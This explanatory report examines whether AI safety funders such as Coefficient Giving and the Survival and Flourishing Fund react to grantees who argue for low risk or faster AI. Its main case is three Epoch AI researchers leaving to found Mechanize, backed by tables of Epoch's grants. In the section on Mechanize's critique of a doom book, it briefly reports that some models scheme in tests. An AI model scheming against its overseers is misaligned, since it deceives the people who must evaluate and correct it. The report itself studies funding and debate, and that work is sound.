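# AI safety grantees who later argued for low risk or faster development, and how their funders responded

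## The funders, the grantees and the charge that grants depend on conclusions

Safety philanthropy is private giving meant to reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It funds research on keeping AI systems under control, policy work, training for newcomers to the field and studies of how fast AI is improving. Much of the money comes from a small circle of donors, most of whom made their fortunes in technology. Critics say these donors give grants to people who conclude that AI may cause a catastrophe, and would stop if those people concluded otherwise. A few grantees have later argued in public that the danger is small, or that AI should arrive sooner. Some of their funders' responses are on the public record, so the accusation can be at least partly checked.

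### Who pays

The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name largely because it wanted to advise more donors. It had directed over $100 million from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by mid-November. But the couple's fortune accounts for the vast majority of the roughly $7 billion the organisation has directed since 2014, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That money has gone to about a dozen causes, including AI, malaria, farm animals and housing policy.

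AI safety funding is highly concentrated. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that a small grant platform keeps up to date, lists Coefficient Giving at $409 million in 2025, including a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. It lists Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, at $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) at $35 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70 percent of the total in the digest's table, though the table counts some money twice. The SFF was for years the grantmaking vehicle of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him as a second funder and took on $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main round, so Coefficient Giving and the SFF now share a donor.

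### From first conversation to renewal

Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees itself and only sometimes runs open calls. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a staff investigator usually talks to a candidate and sends senior colleagues a short write-up. If they are interested, the investigator spends one to three months on the case, which takes about twenty hours of the candidate's time. A manager and the senior leadership then review a longer write-up and approve the grant, send it back for changes or turn it down. Coefficient Giving generally sends a formal recommendation for each approved grant to a funding partner, such as Good Ventures, which does its own legal checks and makes the grant. Partners have funded over 99.5 percent of the grants recommended to them, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

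That last figure shows that donors almost never overrule the staff at the final step. This could be because the donors have no preferences, or because the staff know what the donors dislike and never recommend it. Any influence a candidate's opinions have comes earlier, in conversations and write-ups that nobody outside sees.

After a grant is paid, the investigator usually checks in about every six months and by default asks for no written report. Each grant runs for a fixed term. Near the end of the term, a grantee eligible for renewal is investigated again, much as before but with a focus on progress since the last grant and the case for another. If the new sum is not much larger, staff often skip the opening stage. Renewal is therefore the usual point at which a funder can react to something a grantee has said, because it can let the old grant expire without having to cancel it.

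General support is money that an organisation can spend as it thinks best. Coefficient Giving's 2025 award to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, was general support, worth $25.6 million over three years. A funder that has lost enthusiasm for a grantee can refuse further funding, or switch from general support to funding a named project it still likes.

Tallinn's fund uses a different process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes. A dozen outside evaluators each estimated how much good additional dollars would do for every applicant, and Tallinn similarly stated how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software simulated the resulting allocations, the participants argued and revised, and Tallinn made final adjustments. The evaluators sat in three panels and did not have to agree. The Machine Intelligence Research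 Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its grim forecasts, was recommended for $1.6 million, of which $46,000 came from the main panel and the rest from a panel concerned with freedom. An applicant can evidently do well even if most evaluators find it unconvincing. However, Tallinn also publishes his priorities as guidance for applicants. According to Manifund's summary, they include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which could deter people who want AI to come faster from applying.

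### The accusation

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in November 2025 that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that his evidence was the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She says that Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried have together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing "existential risk" from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers in AI and biosecurity made a related complaint, that Open Philanthropy and like-minded donors were skewing how policymakers discuss AI safety by paying for staff in Congress and federal agencies.

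These sums show that donors worried about AI risk fund people who share that worry, which is to be expected, just as a cancer charity mostly funds people who think cancer is worth curing. The accusation is serious only if the same people would lose the money by reaching a different conclusion. That would be conclusion-conditioned grantmaking, which means giving, renewing or refusing money according to what the grantee concludes rather than the quality or usefulness of the work.

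The strongest version of the charge that the facts above allow is as follows. One couple's fortune pays for most of the field, and their advisers choose grantees mostly by invitation and decide on renewals in private. A researcher who falls out of favour has few other funders to turn to, and knows it. Even if everyone involved is honest, this arrangement can produce a body of research that leans towards alarm, which legislators then read as independent expertise.

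Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, gives the most direct testimony that Open Philanthropy's funding depended on opinions. Sacks says the funder paid for alarm, but Yudkowsky thinks its bias ran the other way. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* he writes that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy believed that human-level AI was probably about thirty years away and that the chance of ruin was under ten percent, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding". He recalls staff telling him in person that two reports with roughly those conclusions, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on that sort of worldview.

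His account is a memory of a spoken remark. He has a stake in the matter, and he published the account so that people could refute it. One researcher who replied had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded. This researcher accepted the two numbers as a fair summary of the organisation around 2020 but doubted that they changed many technical grants. The researcher argued that almost everyone prefers to act on the scenarios in which AI comes soon and goes badly, because those are easier to influence, so a funder at ten percent and a funder at fifty would support much the same research. If that is right, a funder's beliefs matter less for laboratory work than for advocacy and forecasting, where the conclusion is a large part of what the funder gets.

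The exchange also shows that "low risk" is relative, since most people find an estimate of ten percent alarming and Yudkowsky finds it complacent. For the purposes of the charge, a grantee holds a low-risk view if they think catastrophe is improbable, or much less probable than the funders think it is.

### Retaliation, screening and trimming

Three different accusations travel under the one charge, and a grantee's public change of mind bears on each of them differently.

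The crudest version of the charge is that funders punish grantees who change their minds. If a researcher announces halfway through a three-year grant that catastrophe is unlikely, a funder that retaliates would refuse to renew the grant, or would make the renewal smaller, shorter or tied to a named project. Taking back money already promised would be clearer evidence of retaliation, and it has happened. In October 2026, according to Manifund, the SFF cancelled the unpaid remainder of a recommendation over a researcher's public statements. If the grant is renewed at the same size or larger, the funder did not retaliate in that case.

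Two things make it hard to tell whether a funder is responding to a grantee's conclusions. Budgets have grown so quickly that an unchanged grant can be a much smaller share of the total. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's budget for catastrophic risks is going from $409 million in 2025 to a planned $1 billion in 2026. A funder may also refuse a grant for ordinary reasons, such as the lead researchers leaving, the work going badly, or the grantee moving on to something outside the funder's purpose. The last of these is hard to separate from the grantee's conclusions, because a person who stops believing in a danger will often stop working on it, which gives a funder of that work an ordinary reason to stop funding them.

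Screening means that funders choose only people who already agree with them, before any money moves. A funder that finds its own grantees can do this without noticing, because people its investigators never think to call leave no rejected applications. Grantees who became optimistic after the award are not evidence against screening, since they agreed with the funder when they were chosen. The useful evidence is grants to people already on record as sceptics. If funders screened strictly, there would be none. If they only leaned towards agreement, there would be a few, perhaps for smaller sums. Measuring that lean would require a list of everyone the funders refused or never approached, and no such list exists. Because a renewal repeats the investigation, a funder that screened every time would also drop a grantee who had changed sides. From outside, this would look the same as retaliation,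 and the grantee would lose the funding either way.

In the trimming version of the charge, grantees guess what the funder would like to hear and shade their views to match, without being asked. Open Philanthropy's staff seem to have taken this possibility seriously. The researcher who answered Yudkowsky remembers asking one of them for an opinion on a question about AI. The staff member refused because grantees might overfit to it. That is a single conversation, and withholding staff opinions has a limited effect when the organisation publishes long reports on the same questions. The researcher allows that grantees may have conformed anyway, but attributes the deference that did exist more to Open Philanthropy's reputation for careful thought than to its money.

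If grantees hold back their views to protect their funding, the public never hears those views. The grantees who argue openly for low risk are the ones this pressure failed to silence, so their cases can't show how many others kept quiet, however well their funders treated them. Timing offers weak evidence. If grantees tend to speak up only after their last payment, or once they have another income, one possible explanation is that they were cautious while funded. That question arises with the Epoch AI researchers who left in 2025 to found the startup Mechanize. Even rare retaliation could matter, because one well-known punishment could keep dozens of other grantees careful for years.

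### The opposite complaint

Other critics think that safety money has done too little to hold AI back. Salon (2024) argued that the loudest people warning of doom have been "disproportionately responsible" for starting and sustaining the race to build human-level AI, more so than those who openly want to speed it up. Its first example was Tallinn. The best-known grant of this kind is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

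If these critics are right, we would expect funders to keep supporting grantees who turn to acceleration, which means arguing or working for faster development of AI. That puts funders in a bind, because renewing such a grant clears them of retaliation but supports this other complaint. The two complaints also concern different things. A grantee can speed up AI while sincerely believing it dangerous, so what grantees say about risk is poor evidence of whether safety money has hastened AI. Better evidence is what they built or published, and what others did with it.

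### Which cases can count

A case is evidence about whether grants depend on conclusions only if three things are public: a grant, a statement by the grantee that the risk is low or that AI should be developed faster, and a later funding decision about that grantee. That decision can be a renewal, a new grant, or a refusal or withdrawal that one of the parties has disclosed. The absence of a later listed grant does not count as a decision, because many grants are one-off and the published lists are incomplete.

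Coefficient Giving keeps a database of grants for each of its funds. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it promises to publish the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months, with exceptions where publicity could endanger grantees or hamper their work. Manifund noted in November 2026 that the database was missing a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July, and a grant of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research. The absence of a renewal from the database, especially a recent one, is therefore weak evidence that funding ended.

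Funders' reasons for making grants are harder to find than the amounts. Under Open Philanthropy's earlier policy, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff drafted text for each page describing the grant "and why we made it". The organisation wrote these summaries for most grants from 2012 until the middle of 2025, so for later grants outsiders can usually learn little beyond the amount and date. The SFF publishes each round's recommendations by recipient and amount. The databases and the SFF's lists contain only successes. People who never got a first grant can serve as a comparison, but their cases cannot show how a funder treats a grantee who dissents.

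Among the qualifying cases, sceptical writing published before a grant, when the funder could have known about it, bears on whether funders screen applicants for their views, while writing published afterwards bears on whether they retaliate. The dates can mislead, because a researcher may have held a view privately for years before publishing it, which can look like a change of mind. Most grants also go to organisations rather than to the individuals who hold the opinions. When one employee of a research institute writes that the danger is overblown, the decision on the institute's next renewal concerns everyone who works there, so it is weak evidence of what the funder thinks of the essay.

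## Epoch AI researchers leave to found Mechanize, 2025

In April 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI, a forecasting institute funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, announced Mechanize, a startup that would try to automate every job in the economy. Within days, Epoch's director wrote that he also wanted AI to come faster. People concerned with AI safety funding then argued at length about what grantees owe donors who expected something else.

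### A forecasting institute

Seven people founded Epoch in 2022, including Jaime Sevilla, its director, and Tamay Besiroglu. They wanted to clarify when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They collected data on past trends, beginning with the computing power used to train more than a hundred AI models. They also used methods from economics and statistics to build forecasting models that took those trends as inputs. They hoped to inform decisions about AI by grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers.

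That mission doesn't include a position on how dangerous AI is, but Epoch developed among people who had one. It worked closely with Open Philanthropy, whose researcher Tom Davidson advised it. In early 2023 it raised money on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main meeting place of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many safety donors. It was still recruiting there in December 2024.

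People have worried since Epoch was founded that its work might speed up AI. When the founders announced the institute in 2022, a reader noted that The Economist had printed their charts under the headline "The blessings of scale", and asked how they would avoid exciting people about building larger models. A member of the team answered that staff had dropped a project or cut something from an article at least three times to avoid drawing attention to it. But the same person thought that AI safety had become too secretive, and that talk of scaling was unlikely to push large companies much further because they already had huge incentives to invest. Donors who read that exchange already knew that Epoch leaned towards openness.

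### What the founders had said at Epoch

Besiroglu founded Mechanize with two Epoch colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. All three had been open about their opinions. Besiroglu had debated the economist Matt Clancy in *03*, an issue of the magazine Asterisk about AI, on whether AI could bring explosive growth, many times faster than today's. An essay in Epoch's newsletter argued that most of AI's value would come from automating work broadly, and the company was later founded on that premise.

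Barnett had gone furthest in arguing that the risk was low. He wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent, barring a global pause, while he put it below 20. He also complained that MIRI's researchers relied on analogies and rarely predicted anything that would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could prove them wrong. One listener of Epoch's podcasts reported that by the last hour of a debate between Barnett and Erdil, both were close to laughing at the traditional arguments for AI risk.

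Barnett's published figure, "below 20 percent," could mean 15 percent or 1 percent. It does not show that his estimate was clearly lower than that of Open Philanthropy, his employer's main funder, which Yudkowsky recalls being under ten percent around 2020. Barnett rejected MIRI's reasoning and its conclusion that the world should stop building AI, but many Open Philanthropy employees would have rejected both too.

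### The launch

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, published on 17 April, that they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data "that will enable the full automation of the economy". They wrote that current AI models are unreliable, lose track of long tasks and cannot carry out long plans. Mechanize would let models practise using a computer, finishing long tasks with no clear measure of success, coordinating with others and changing priorities after an interruption, as people do at work. They noted that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide over three times as much, and they wanted the abundance from automation "as soon as possible".

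Mechanize builds environments for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, describes each environment as a prompt, a working codebase and a grader that decides whether the model succeeded. The company started with software because a program can grade code automatically. Mechanize says on its website that it trains no models itself and sells these environments to "the leading AI labs", the companies whose progress many safety donors would like to slow.

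Mechanize's launch backers were the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. All Global News' *AI Startup Aims to Replace Human Workers* also lists Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who is not on the company's own list.

Epoch reposted the announcement and wished its departing staff luck, which some readers took as an endorsement. Others were furious. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." More important to the argument about money, Dyos also reported that Barnett had already left Epoch, but that Erdil said he and Besiroglu would stay "for another month or so". For those weeks, Erdil and Besiroglu drew salaries from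 a charity while publicly committed to their own company. That is common when founders leave a job, and nobody has shown that they did company work on Epoch's time.

### Sevilla's position

Sevilla stayed at Epoch. He said he had turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought Epoch's work did more good. But he too disagreed with many of Epoch's supporters. He wrote that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI risk, and that "as I learned more and the situation unfolded I have become more skeptical". He said he had tried to be open about this, but he had changed his mind often and found it time-consuming to announce every change. He said he was speaking only for himself and that Epoch's staff held a range of views, which he thought they needed to forecast well.

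He then said he expected nearly full automation of society by about 2045. He was worried about concentrated power and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose their hold on the economy and government as AI takes over their roles, but not very worried about a violent takeover by AI. He thought nobody was likely to robustly solve alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). He opposed export controls on AI. He put the probability that AI would turn out bad for humanity on balance at 15 percent, and he supported faster development so that people could benefit sooner.

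Fifteen percent is a substantial risk, although "bad on balance" includes many outcomes less severe than the ruin Yudkowsky had in mind. Sevilla differed from the safety funders mostly in how much he would give up to reduce that risk. He wrote that he would not wait a hundred years to cut it from 15 percent to 1, because nearly everyone he knows would be dead by then, but that he would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold. Whether explosive growth came in ten years or twenty might matter a great deal for some of his older relatives, a concern he called selfish.

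Some people who had worked alongside Epoch concluded from these statements that existential risk was not among Sevilla's main reasons for running it, whatever probability he assigned to the risk. Others replied that a person can care about a risk without sacrificing everything else to reduce it, and that gradual disempowerment is itself an existential risk on many definitions. They also noted that Sevilla had said it should not be up to him alone to make that tradeoff for everybody else. His choice of job supports the second view a little, since someone who only wanted AI sooner probably wouldn't choose a career measuring it.

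One critic thought that people who work on AI professionally should weigh everyone's interests equally, just as a legislator should not favour her own mother. The reply was that Epoch could help Sevilla's relatives only by helping everyone alive. On this view, he gives living people more weight than future ones, as plenty of effective altruists do. The critic fairly answered that earlier AI does more for older people, who may not live to see it otherwise, so favouring one's parents can still tilt a judgment about speed. But people were upset by Sevilla's conclusion rather than by his favouring his family. As another participant noticed, nobody would have complained about him loving his family if he had thought AI more dangerous. A campaigner who wants AI to stop for the sake of her children favours her relatives just as much.

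### Whether the money was turned against its purpose

The angriest accusation was that the three had taken money meant for AI safety and used the results to speed up AI development. Barnett rejected this. He said he had never taken funds earmarked for slowing AI down and that, as far as he knew, the grant that supported him had never mentioned slowing AI. He also said that Mechanize was a new company that shared no money or operations with Epoch. He thought it absurd for someone to be bound for life by the wishes of a donor who had once supported their employer.

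Barnett's accuser conceded part of this and reworded the charge, saying the funders had paid for an understanding of AI trends that would help make AI safer without accidentally speeding it up. That is probably close to what the funders wanted. Barnett was an employee and may not have seen what Epoch agreed with its donors, so his statement, which he qualified with "as far as I know", is weak evidence about the terms.

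A more careful critic argued for a temporary obligation instead of a lifelong one. Governments often bar departing officials from certain jobs for a while, partly to prevent abuse and partly because even the appearance of abuse damages public trust. If a young lawyer learned the trade at a conservation charity's expense and then went straight to a logging company for much more money, the environmentalists would have reason to feel used, even if the lawyer broke no promise and took no documents. The critic still said he would probably acquit Barnett, but he did not want anyone to draw a general lesson from that.

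The comparison with the charity's lawyer fits Epoch badly, because the lawyer was hired to take a side. Epoch is more like a surveyor whom the charity paid to map the forest, and the loggers can use the map too. Sevilla made this argument about Epoch's output, pointing out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very fast progress, rely heavily on its data although he disagrees with both. If the funders wanted good measurements, they received them, and people far more alarmed than Sevilla have used them.

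Part of the complaint still holds, because a grant also pays for skill, contacts and reputation, and the founders took these with them. Besiroglu could tell investors he had co-founded Epoch AI, which measures how capable AI models are, and press coverage of Mechanize almost always mentions this. Donors cannot stop grantees from taking such advantages with them unless they control where those people work next.

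### Returning unspent grants

A second proposal was that Epoch might have an ethical duty to return what was left of its donors' money, or pass it on to someone else, if those donors would not have funded it for so long had they known how its director's views would change. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, so in spring 2025 it was plausibly still spending money given before that change. The proposer compared Epoch to a progressive campaign group that drifts to the moderate left, which he said should not spend progressives' money on its new position.

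He did not claim that Epoch owed anything. He acknowledged that its change was milder than the campaign group's, that its donors had a good case that they got the forecasts they paid for, and that it was unclear whether the institute had changed or only its director. Another participant asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had recently decided to focus on AI, should then refund donors who had given for its wider work. Nobody offered a standard that would decide both cases.

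A refund rule would do real damage to a research institute like Epoch, which Sevilla says he founded to find out how serious the risk was. If grantees had to return the money when they found the risk smaller than expected, they would have an incentive to stop looking, or to keep quiet until the grant ran out, and donors would be buying the bias that Sacks accuses them of buying. The rule is reasonable for a campaign group, because its supporters pay for the conclusion. The proposal also bears on an older dispute over grant length. After the collapse of Bankman-Fried's FTX, many charities argued for longer grants, since short ones leave grantees dependent on whoever decides on renewal. But longer grants leave more time for a grantee's opinions to change, so a funder has to accept one drawback or the other.

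### What the founders may have carried over

The departures raised the question of whether the founders took Epoch's unpublished work with them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Dyos quotes a reply to Besiroglu, without naming its writer, that called the launch an "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research was feeding directly into the development of the most advanced models. All Global News attributes a reworded version to Habryka. Suspicion about Epoch's work predated Mechanize. In December 2024, Epoch had disclosed that OpenAI paid for the development of one of its benchmarks, which OpenAI then used to present its o3 model, and critics said Epoch should have disclosed this sooner.

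Barnett answered that the company did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs "in any substantial capacity". One questioner thought the wording left room for some use. Barnett thought it unfair that people still treated the accusation as credible when he had denied it and they had no evidence. The denial does contain two qualifiers, but nobody has produced a file, a dataset or a contract that contradicts it.

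What Mechanize built later offers some indirect evidence of how useful Epoch's work was to it. *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), describes GBA Eval, a test that Mechanize released in May 2026. A coding agent has 24 hours to write, from scratch, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. Epoch's best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of mathematics problems, and its main datasets record the size and computing power of AI models. Neither would help much in building simulated software jobs.

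The founders clearly took from Epoch the belief that AI's value lies in ordinary labour, and Epoch had already published it. One critic would not be surprised if Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had helped him decide that such a company could be profitable. It probably did, but anyone else could have read the same charts.

### Screening for values

Some critics concluded that funders and safety organisations should choose people who share their values. Others argued more mildly that funders should consider the whole organisation as well as the proposal, and that if Epoch's funders were worried about its staff, it was partly up to them to ask questions or demand guarantees.

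The most developed version of the criticism is that Mechanize damaged the trust that all sceptics at forecasting institutes depend on. Institutes need sceptics because people who agree about everything will make the same mistakes. But they can include sceptics only if colleagues and funders trust them not to use what they learn to start a business that speeds up AI. After Mechanize, a funder that wants a variety of opinion must worry about paying for the next such company, and outsiders may share less with institutes that hire sceptics, which makes things harder for the sceptics who stayed.

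This is a better argument than "traitor", and it has some force as a prediction about how cautious people behave. But screening for values means choosing grantees by their conclusions, and here supporters of safety work were openly recommending it. It would also have worked poorly. A test in 2022 might have turned Barnett away but would have passed Sevilla, who says that his scepticism came later. A funder more worried about competing businesses than about opinions could instead set conditions on business activity, such as a waiting period before staff start a competing venture, or rules on who may use unpublished data. Such terms are hard to negotiate and harder to enforce, and one of the critics doubted that the safety community could impose them at all. But they would apply equally to alarmists and sceptics who leave for an AI company.

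### How good the defences are

Defenders of Epoch made two general replies. The first was that it had never called itself a safety organisation, and its founding statement supports this. In it, Epoch promised forecasts, which are useful to people on every side. A donor in 2023 could still reasonably have inferred a commitment to safety, because Epoch asked for money on a forum full of people worried about AI and included no disclaimer. The donors were partly to blame for the misunderstanding, since the mission statement was a few paragraphs long and they could easily have read it.

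The second reply was that everyone knew what the founders thought. This is well supported for Barnett, who had publicly disagreed with MIRI. The evidence is weaker for Besiroglu and Erdil, and consists of a debate about economic growth, some podcasts, and the impression of several readers that all three founders had doubted the standard arguments "for a while".

The claim that Epoch's outlook should have surprised nobody barely holds for Sevilla. One defender of the claim quoted Sevilla's support for faster AI, then admitted that Sevilla had posted the statement that same day. The defender had been thinking of another statement, in which Sevilla called slowing AI down a mistake, but that dated only from January 2025. A donor who gave in 2023 could therefore have read Barnett's opinions but not Sevilla's, perhaps because Sevilla did not yet hold them.

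### Whether Open Philanthropy funded Mechanize

No known record shows that Open Philanthropy funded Mechanize, though some people have since said or implied that it did. The backers the company has named are private investors, and Barnett denied that any philanthropic money he had received went into it. One writer who had suggested that Open Philanthropy funded the company agreed, when challenged, that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly done so, and promised to correct the statement.

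The same writer still claimed that Open Philanthropy's money had probably supported early work on the startup through the founders' Epoch salaries. The writer had searched for evidence and found only Epoch's published research on the economics of automation. The claim is hard to refute, because people usually think about a company before they announce it, and there was an overlap of about a month. But paying someone's salary while they form a plan is very different from funding the plan, and it leaves the funder with no grant to the company to renew or withdraw. Mechanize never depended on safety philanthropy, so we cannot learn from its success or failure how such funders treat people who disagree with them.

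### From the launch to the Google deal

In June 2025, Besiroglu still told an audience that he wanted a fully automated economy and wanted to "make that happen as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). At the launch, he had told reporters that wages could rise because people would become more valuable in the roles AI could not fill, and that people also live on rents, dividends and welfare.

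In November 2025 the founders challenged their critics directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. They wrote that safety researchers have no single agreed argument and that the book comes closest to one.

Yudkowsky and Soares reason partly from evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to have children, but humans ended up wanting other things, so they argue that training an AI will likewise fail to produce the goals its makers intend. The Mechanize founders answered that evolution is a poor analogy because it can only keep or discard whole genomes, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts each of a model's internal numbers in the direction that improves its behaviour. They also disputed the evidence that AI models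 have alien drives, arguing that models that scheme in tests or produce antisemitic abuse are failing in recognisably human ways. They rejected the claim that humanity gets only one try, because developers have made each generation of models better behaved by learning from the last.

The two sides disagree on the last point. Yudkowsky's supporters accept that people can align weak models somewhat and are getting better at it. But they claim that the first system strong enough to take over will be different from all of those, and that a mistake with it cannot be corrected. Success with weaker systems supports the founders only if the strong system resembles them, which Yudkowsky's supporters deny. Another reader complained that Barnett and colleagues would accept only empirical evidence, and that Yudkowsky had answered that demand years before.

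Barnett and his two co-authors published the essay after they had found another income, but its title repeats a complaint he had made about MIRI before Mechanize existed. He gained the co-authors and a larger audience when he left Epoch, while his central objection stayed the same. In his case at least, there is little sign that he had held back because of philanthropic funding.

Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* reports that Mechanize received a new $9.1 million investment in April 2026 from Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot, at a valuation of $500 million. In August, according to Dina, Google was negotiating to pay more than $1.5 billion, over three times that valuation, to hire part of Mechanize's staff of about 35 and take a non-exclusive license to its technology.

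Google completed the deal. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a report by Business Insider, cites Besiroglu's LinkedIn page as evidence that he joined Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in August. More than ten engineers reportedly joined too. Google wanted them because some of its recent models were weak at programming, the skill that Mechanize's environments train. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi.

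The critics were right to take Mechanize seriously, because Google does not offer such sums for work that makes no difference to its models. The offer seems to weaken the argument, made by several people in 2025, that the uproar was overdone because startups with enormous ambitions usually fail and this one had little chance of speeding AI up noticeably. How much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of Mechanize is unclear, since other companies sell similar environments and Google could have hired other people.

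## What Epoch AI's funders paid before and after Mechanize

Mechanize never took safety money, so the funders' reaction to it shows only in their later grants to Epoch AI. Epoch's funding page lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Open Philanthropy gave about $21.8 million in six grants between June 2022 and April 2025. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it gave about $26.1 million in three more grants in 2026, including $22.7 million in October.

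### The grants

The dates and sums below are Epoch's. The purposes and terms come from Epoch or, where it gives none, from the funders' own databases.

| Month | Funder | Sum | Purpose | Published term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,960,000 | General support | None |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" | None |
| March 2023 | Carl Shulman | $100,000 | General support | None |
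| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $6,922,565 | General support | None |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $4,132,488 | General support | Two years |
| September 2024 | Sentinel Bio | $80,000 | Tracking biological AI models | None |
| January 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support | None |
| January 2025 | Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support | None |
| January 2025 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark | None |
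| March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements | None |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $8,500,000 | General support | None |
| September 2025 | Sentinel Bio | $85,000 | Tracking biological AI models | None |
| December 2025 | Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research | None |
| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Not given | FrontierMath: Open Problems pilot | None |
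| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public data-centre tracker | None |
| May 2026 | SFF | $195,000 | General support | None |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | Computing budget | None |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | General support | None |
| October 2026 | SFF | $451,000 | General support | None |

Open Philanthropy and its successor account for about 96 percent of these donations. If they had withdrawn their funding to punish Epoch, no other donor on the list could have made up the loss.

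Open Philanthropy published brief reasons for its grants to Epoch. Its *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes research on trends in machine learning and forecasts of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy described the 2023 grant as helping people understand the pace of progress and its economic effects. Both summaries place the work under "potential risks from advanced AI", but neither mentions slowing AI down or any view that Epoch should hold. That fits Barnett's claim that his funding never came with such a purpose, although the grant agreements may include terms that the public summaries omit.

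### A ten-month disagreement over one grant

Epoch dates the $4,132,488 grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists the award date as February 2025. If Good Ventures were right, Open Philanthropy would have awarded Epoch nothing in 2024 and then $12.7 million in the three months around the Mechanize launch.

Epoch's date is almost certainly right. An older copy of its funding page, *Our Funding*, includes gifts from January 2025 but not the $8.5 million grant, so staff must have written it in early 2025. That copy already dates the disputed grant to April 2024. If the grant had really arrived ten months later, staff would have misdated it within weeks of receiving it, which is very unlikely.

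Epoch AI's accounts also suggest that the disputed grant was awarded in 2024. Epoch reported raising $7 million that year (*2024 Impact Report*). Without the disputed grant, its only listed donation for 2024 is $80,000, so companies, governments and small donors would have had to supply nearly all the rest. Epoch reported raising $10.3 million in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), which is too little to include both the $4.1 million and the $8.5 million grants, assuming that it counts each grant in full in the year of the award.

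Good Ventures' date may be related to Epoch's legal status. Epoch operated under a fiscal sponsor, a larger charity that held its money and ran its administration, until it became an independent charity in early 2025. Good Ventures may have reissued the grant to the new organisation and recorded the date of the reissue, but this is a guess.

### How much a year

Only the April 2024 grant has a published term, but Epoch's budgets give some idea of how long the earlier grants were meant to last. In early 2023 the *Epoch Impact Report 2022* asked for $6.07 million to cover October 2023 to September 2025, so Epoch apparently expected its first $1.96 million to last until about September 2023, at roughly $1.5 million a year. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $6.9 million, some $850,000 more than Epoch had asked for, or about $3.5 million a year over the two years in the budget. The 2024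 grant added about $2.1 million a year.

Together these would have paid Epoch about $5.5 million a year, but it spent only $3 million in 2024 and $5 million in 2025. Either it was building reserves or the 2023 grant was meant to last longer than the budget suggests.

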